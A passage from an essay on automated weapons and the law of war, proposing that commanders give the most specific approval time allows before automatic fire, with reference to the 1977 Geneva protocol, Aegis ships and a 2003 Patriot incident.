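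The law of war comes closer to separating the two cases. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time available, so the duty requires more of the commander than of the captain. But it doesn't require a person to verify the target, and a government could argue that its software does this better.

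A policy could close that gap by requiring the most specific approval that time allows. The ship's officer has time to approve firing on eight fast missiles as a group but not one by one, so the policy would require group approval and allow automatic fire only against later missiles that she could not approve in time. The commander would have to approve each launcher unless she could show that the link would fail or that the launcher would escape during the delay.

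Such a rule would be hard to follow in combat, because a crew under attack has no time to work out which form of approval applies. The crew would have to decide this beforehand for each kind of threat and practise it, or they might confuse the settings as the Patriot battalion did in 2003. Ships with Aegis could follow the rule with their existing equipment, which already accepts different settings for different kinds of track.
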